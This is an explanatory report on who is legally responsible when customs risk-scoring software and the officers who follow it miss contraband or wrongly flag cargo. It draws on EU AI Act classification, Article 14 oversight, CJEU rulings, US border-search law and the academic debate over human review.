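Gerrit G. admitted letting through at least five shipments. Re-inspecting 1% of all released containers would give about a 5% chance of opening at least one of the five. Re-inspecting 20% of the containers that staff had removed from selection would raise that chance to 67%. If staff remove ten containers a day, this would add two inspections a day, which a large port could probably manage.

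This targeted check covers only removals that the system records. If someone weakens a risk profile, no container shows up as removed. The service could run the old and new versions of a profile on the same declarations, then re-inspect some of the goods that only the old version would have selected. It would also need to keep the choice of containers secret from the staff who control the profiles.

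Honest officers also miss contraband, so finding it in released goods does not prove that the officer who released them was corrupt. In February 2022, an alert forced a search of a car that Leonard George, an officer at San Ysidro, had agreed to let through, and the search found 100 kg of methamphetamine. The seizure did not stop him from later letting in another vehicle with 91 kg of drugs, Newsday reported. He was eventually sentenced to 23 years in prison.

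## Who answers for an inspection decision in law

A criminal court can decide who is to blame when an officer takes money to release a container, but responsibility is much harder to assign when an honest officer follows a wrong score. The people who shaped that decision worked in different offices, and each knew only part of the case. Two invented cases, one in the Netherlands and one in Texas, help show where the law places responsibility and where it leaves gaps.

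### A container released at Rotterdam

Suppose a refrigerated container of bananas arrives at Rotterdam. Its risk score is 12 out of 100, and customs inspects only containers that score 60 or more, so the system puts it in the green channel and releases it. Two days later, warehouse workers find 200 kg of cocaine that smugglers had hidden behind a panel without the importer's knowledge.

The main law is the Union Customs Code, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013* (2013). Under Article 46, customs authorities "may carry out any customs controls they deem necessary", but they must base controls other than random checks primarily on electronic risk analysis. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2447* (2015) normally requires them to do this analysis before the goods arrive, provided they received the advance data on time.

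Customs could therefore have inspected the bananas despite the low score. Releasing them was probably lawful too, because the power to inspect does not oblige customs to inspect every container. If an officer had doubts and could not act on them, as some Belgian officers described, the obstacle would be how the service organised its work rather than Article 46.

| | What they knew | What they controlled | Record to look for |
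|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | The green channel, if anything | A request for an inspection | Login, time and any note |
| Supervisor | How many staff were free | Priorities and dock time | Roster and instructions |
| Profile designer | Past finds, and gaps in them | Criteria, weights and threshold | Profile version in force that day |
| Supplier | Test results and known weaknesses | The model and its updates | Contract, test reports, update history |
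| Customs authority | Overall results | Approval, funding and random checks | Evaluations and approval decisions |

The officer had the least influence and may never have seen the case. The profile designer chose the threshold, but for all declarations and perhaps years earlier. The authority decided how many low-scoring containers to open at random, and these random inspections were probably the only routine check that could have exposed the gap. An investigator could easily overlook that decision because it is not recorded in the container's file.

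A full record helps an honest officer defend a decision to release goods that the system did not flag. If customs kept only the release and the officer's login, the officer would appear solely responsible. Keeping the score, the profile version and what the screen displayed as well would let an investigator see that the officer had received no warning.

Customs can still verify a declaration after releasing the goods, under Article 48 of the same European Union regulation. But people harmed by drugs from a missed container have almost no practical remedy. National law governs claims for damages against customs, and a claimant would have to show that the drugs came from that container and caused the harm, and that customs had a duty to stop it.

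The supplier answers mainly to customs, under its contract. If the contract promises only that the software will be available 95% of the time, customs may have no claim over a low score. EU product liability law will expressly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury and certain damage to property, not for a trader's lost time.

### How the AI Act classifies customs software

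The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including some in law enforcement (point 6) and some in migration and border control (point 7). Under Recital 59 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems.

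The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats customs services as law enforcement only in certain cases, particularly when they prevent, investigate or detect customs crimes. Checks on imports, exports and transit are normally administrative. The table combines examples from the draft with others from the Commission's online AI Act service desk.

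| Intended use of the software | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Estimate whether goods break import rules | No |
| Detect weapons, suspicious parcels or other objects | No |
| Search shipping data for signs of trafficked goods | No |
| Send a vehicle with an unusually long journey for a technical check | No |
| Use that journey to flag a named traveller as a migration risk | Yes |
| Detect people hidden in vehicles | Yes |

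The same X-ray scanner could therefore run both high-risk software and software that is not high-risk. A tool that marks a person behind the cargo in a trailer would be high-risk, but one that marks a block of cocaine would not. When several components work together, the Commission would assess the combination. Its draft gives the example of AI that produces only group statistics and a hand-written rule engine that applies them to named travellers, which are high-risk together but not separately.

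The classification is less certain when customs screens goods for drugs. Under the draft, a goods-risk system that customs also uses to detect crimes is high-risk if it matches one of the uses in point 6. Those uses are assessing the risk that a person will offend or become a victim, profiling people, detecting lies and evaluating the reliability of evidence. A drug-risk score for a container of bananas matches none of them closely, so it would probably not be high-risk.

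The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The Commission could still change the examples in the draft, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. Human review matters more under a separate rule, which bans predicting solely from profiling that a person will commit a crime. The European Commission says consignment scores fall outside this ban, even when they use an importer's criminal record, because they rest on verifiable facts about the goods and the trader's past, and because a person reviews the result before customs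 acts. The second reason is hard to defend if the review consists of one click.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

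Neither article sets a minimum time for deciding each case. Even if a supplier builds a clear override button, a customs service could give its officers only ten seconds to decide whether to press it.

Users of high-risk systems must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum may be too short for smuggling cases. In July 2017, for example, a Rotterdam court sentenced Gerrit G. in a case involving a shipment from November 2014.

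These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. If a border agency started using a system before that date and its design does not change significantly, the agency and the supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The grace period covers the type and model, so the agency could install more units of the same design after December 2027.

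Software that detects hidden people could therefore operate for almost four more years without Article 14 applying to it. Article 14 will not apply at any date to cargo scores outside the high-risk group. Customs still has one general duty for those scores if they count as AI, which hand-written rules may not. It must support its staff in learning about AI, but under the 2026 amendment it need not guarantee that any officer reaches a particular level.

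### Central risk analysis after the 2026 reform

The EU has also replaced the Union Customs Code. The new code entered into force in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026), but most of its provisions apply only after 12 months. Until then, Article 46 of the old code remains the main rule on inspections.

The reform creates an EU Customs Authority in Lille, which should begin work in 2027. According to Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026), the authority will develop EU-level risk analysis and set priority control areas and risk criteria, while national authorities remain responsible for enforcement. The Council of the EU expects the authority to have about 250 staff and says national services will continue their own risk analyses.

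The authority will draw on a central Data Hub, which will replace national systems in stages. The hub will first be used for e-commerce goods in July 2028 and will become compulsory for all importers in March 2034.

The reform adds another office to the banana case. Suppose Lille's criteria rate the route as safe, Dutch analysts add nothing, and an officer in Rotterdam releases the container. The Dutch service could correctly say that it followed the common criteria, and the Lille office could correctly reply that the Dutch could have inspected anyway. A claimant might also need two courts, since claims against EU bodies normally go to the EU courts and claims against national customs go to national ones.

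Central analysis could still clarify responsibility if every score came with the name and version of each profile used to calculate it. Without that record, an investigator could not tell whether an error began in Lille or The Hague.

### Passenger records and credit scores

Two Court of Justice rulings give people more protection against cargo software than the AI Act does. Both concern decisions about individuals.

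*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, concerned airline passenger records. Under an EU directive, national units compare these records with databases and preset criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. A member of staff must individually review every automated match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

The Court tightened this requirement by obliging units to have clear criteria for the review, so that staff treat similar cases alike, and to document their processing, so that others can check whether it was lawful. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention. A self-updating model like the one Korea planned for parcels could not assess EU air passengers in this way unless people controlled the changes.

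The judgment gives a rare figure on human review: in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five of every six people identified by the automated comparison were false matches. They clearly did not approve everything the computer produced. The figure does not show whether they also dismissed some correct matches, because nobody checked what the cleared passengers had done.

The duty applies only to positive matches, so nobody has to review a passenger whom the software did not flag. A similar rule for cargo would not have helped in the banana case. Individual review protects people from wrongful suspicion but does little about contraband that the software misses.

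*SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a bank that refused a loan after a German credit agency calculated the probability that the applicant would repay it. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court rejected the agency's argument that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. Under that argument, only the bank would owe the applicant an explanation, which it could not give because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

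Customs has the same division between the analyst who understands the score and the officer who acts on it. If officers almost always follow the score, a court could treat the score as the decision. But the rule has limits that matter at a port:

- It protects people, so a company that imports bananas cannot use it, although a sole trader might.
- The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect, and a short inspection may not reach that level.
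- EU or national law can authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.
- When customs investigates crime, a separate directive on police data applies, with its own restrictions on automated decisions.

It would also be difficult to prove that officers "draw strongly" on a score. Suppose two offices each follow 98% of red-channel scores. In one, officers spend several minutes on each case and record why they agree. In the other, they open each case for two seconds. The second office has a much weaker claim that its officers make the decisions, even though its agreement rate is the same.

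### A lorry stopped in Texas

Suppose a driver brings frozen vegetables from Mexico into Texas. Software marks a dense patch in the trailer wall, and the officer reading the image refers the lorry for inspection. Officers unload it and drill into the wall. A handheld analyser wrongly indicates a drug in the insulation, so they handcuff and detain the driver. A laboratory test clears him six hours later, by which time part of the load has thawed.

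The image reader knew about the alarm, and the booth officer had the driver's answers. A supervisor could have ended the search sooner. The supplier and the staff who set the alarm's sensitivity knew, or could have found out, how often it flags harmless repairs. CBP decided to use the software and chose what to record. GAO found in 2025 that CBP's systems could not link an officer's decision to the scan. If that is still true, the driver's lawyer may struggle to show what the alarm contributed.

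Under US law, the alarm's accuracy hardly affects whether most of the search was lawful. The Supreme Court allows routine border searches without a warrant or any suspicion. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), it held that officers could remove and dismantle a car's fuel tank without suspicion, and regarded delays of one to two hours at the border as normal. CBP did not need an alarm to unload the lorry, so a wrong alarm does not make the unloading unlawful.

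The law on drilling is less clear. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in *United States v. Rivas* (1998) that officers needed reasonable suspicion to drill into a trailer, but that decision came before the fuel-tank ruling. Six hours in handcuffs may amount to an arrest, which requires probable cause. At the crossing in the earlier example, only 0.6% of alarms were correct, so such an alarm would be very weak evidence by itself. CBP would rely more on the analyser's result.

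The driver and the owner of the vegetables would then face different obstacles to compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongs by its employees, but it excludes claims arising from customs officers' detention of goods. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to goods damaged while customs held them.

| Loss | Possible route | Main obstacle |
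|---|---|---|
| Hours of delay | Complaint to CBP | A routine search needs no suspicion |
| Thawed load, drilled wall | Administrative claim, up to $50,000 | Payment is at the agency's discretion |
| Wrongful arrest | Tort claim against the government | Officers may have had probable cause |
| Violation of constitutional rights | Claim against the officer personally | *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) left very little room for such claims |

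An importer whose goods stay in custody for longer has stronger rights. Customs generally has five working days to release or detain the goods, and must then notify the importer and give the reason. If it has not decided within 30 days, the law treats the goods as refused, and the importer can challenge the refusal. These deadlines are too long to protect frozen goods that can thaw in an afternoon.

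A supplier is also hard to hold liable, because it may be able to use the government contractor defence if it built the software to specifications that CBP had approved. If US officers had released the bananas at a US port like Rotterdam, a claim by someone harmed would probably fail, because the Tort Claims Act also excludes policy choices such as how to allocate inspections.

The driver's employer would not necessarily be better off in the EU. Under the Customs Code, traders can appeal against decisions that concern them directly, and customs must give reasons for decisions that go against them. Choosing a lorry for inspection probably does not count as such a decision, because it settles nothing about the goods. The person who filed the declaration also pays for moving and handling the goods during the examination.

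### US rules for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget set the main federal rules on government AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum applies special safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, privacy or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

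For these uses, agencies must test the software before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the operators and arrange human oversight. They must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop any use that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

DHS publishes an inventory of its AI uses and classifies each one separately, so customs software has no single classification. CBP's facial recognition and its cargo alarms, for example, can be classified differently. An agency can also presume that a use is high-impact and then conclude that it is not.

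The phrase "principal basis" leaves much room for argument. CBP could say an image alarm only prompts an officer to look, and the officer's reading of the image is the basis for the referral. The driver could reply that nobody would have looked at the wall without the alarm. Figures on how often officers refer vehicles that triggered no alarm, and how often they dismiss alarms, would help settle this, but CBP has not published them.

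Cargo software can also seem less intrusive than it is. EPIC (2019), a US privacy group, noted CBP's claim that it used risk scores only on cargo, but argued that the "impact falls on individuals". The Texas driver, for example, spent six hours in handcuffs after an alarm about a trailer wall.

Even a high-impact label would give him little basis for a lawsuit, because the memorandum directs federal agencies and generally gives members of the public no right to sue. The main benefit to him would be a proper appeal process, which could correct his record before his next crossing.

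### The dispute over human oversight

The AI Act, the passenger-records ruling and the US memorandum treat human review as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice from the software, and they often make the result worse when they override it.

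Green also objects that a review requirement can make faulty software look acceptable, because the agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the officer who makes the final decision. He would instead require the agency to show, before adopting software, that it suits the task and that people can actually oversee it. The X-ray experiments partly support his view, since screeners dismissed many correct alarms and missed more knives when an alarm marked the wrong place.

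In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that the operator absorbs the damage and protects the technology's reputation. In the UK Post Office scandal, sub-postmasters went to prison over shortfalls that faulty accounting software had created.

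Sometimes the government, rather than the frontline official, is held responsible for a faulty automated decision. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a false method of averaging income to claim debts from welfare recipients. The courts found the scheme unlawful, and the government compensated many of the victims. Because the same unlawful method was used in every case, it was difficult to present the debts as mistakes by individual officials. A wrong customs score affects one container at a time, so it is much easier to believe that the individual officer made a mistake.

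Defenders of human review reply that it fails mainly under bad conditions. It can work when officers have enough time, information to test the result, authority to disagree and a duty to record their reasons. The best evidence for this view among the cases here is the passenger-record reviewers, who rejected most matches. Zerilli and colleagues also report that holding officials accountable for their decisions seems to reduce over-reliance.

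Each condition takes resources to meet. In the earlier example, software raised 2,510 alarms for 10,000 vehicles. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 125 hours, or nearly 16 eight-hour shifts. A service that funds only two of those shifts has decided that most alarms will get no real review, even if its rules require one.

Green's criticism about information is convincing when officers see only a channel colour. The reply to it is stronger for image alarms, provided the officer also searches the rest of the image.

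The way a customs service asks officers for reasons can also affect their decisions. If officers must write a paragraph to disagree with the system's recommendation but can agree with one click, the form encourages them to agree. A fairer form would ask for a few words either way, such as "dense patch matches repair invoice" or "no explanation for second wall".

Zerilli and colleagues warn that under UK administrative law, an official who follows software uncritically probably "fetters" a discretion that Parliament gave to a person, which is unlawful. But they also recommend barring people from interfering with software that performs substantially better than they do, because human changes can reduce accuracy. A customs service could reconcile these positions by automating the task openly, under a law that permits it, instead of keeping an officer who has no real choice.

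It is too early to say that software is substantially better at the whole customs decision. Few services publish comparable error rates, and officers have the driver's answers and the papers as well as the image. Officers also have little case law to guide them. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six countries, including the United States, France and Germany, and found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of them.

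Despite their dispute, Green and his critics both hold the agency responsible for the conditions of review. If CBP or Dutch customs gives an officer only ten seconds and a colour to go on, the agency should answer for the result. The officer should answer for ignoring something that he or she had the time, information and power to act on.

### Disclosure and the need for secrecy

A trader harmed by a profile cannot challenge it without knowing that it exists. The Netherlands goes further than most countries by describing customs algorithms in a public register. According to the Algorithm Register's *Customs* page, Dutch customs processes over 700 million declarations a year and uses algorithms, together with other signals, to decide which consignments to check.

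The page lists dozens of algorithms by purpose, with separate entries for fireworks, weapons, drug precursors, stolen vehicles and counterfeit goods. Customs classes these entries as "impactful". A typical summary describes an algorithm that uses companies' declaration data to look for a particular risk. Several entries on duties have almost identical summaries, so a reader cannot tell from the list how they differ.

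The field for an impact assessment is blank in many entries. Customs may have made assessments anyway, but the public cannot tell from the register. A journalist or a member of parliament can use the register to find out where customs uses algorithms. The banana importer could not learn from it why the container scored 12, nor could a fireworks dealer learn why customs keeps opening his shipments.

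Customs has good reason to keep some details of its risk scoring secret. A smuggler who knew that a route added 30 points and that inspections began at 60 could rearrange a shipment to score 55. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold such details under an exemption for investigative techniques. Even under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems for law enforcement and border control are registered in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

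But most of the information that shows whether a customs service is doing its job would not help a smuggler. Customs could publish when it last evaluated each profile, who approved the profile, how many inspections found nothing and how often officers overrode it. A smuggler could not use any of this to work out how to lower a score. Even the share of random inspections would be fairly safe to publish, because knowing that customs opens 1% of containers at random does not help anyone avoid being in that 1%.

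Individual cases need more detail than that, and the passenger-records ruling offers a workable compromise. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court, but the authority need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If they do go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the software applied them. The passengers must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

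Under a similar arrangement for cargo, the fireworks dealer would receive a general reason, such as "repeated differences between declared and actual weight", which he could correct or dispute. A judge or an independent auditor could examine the exact weights and threshold in private. This would work only if customs had kept the version of the profile used on the day of the inspection.
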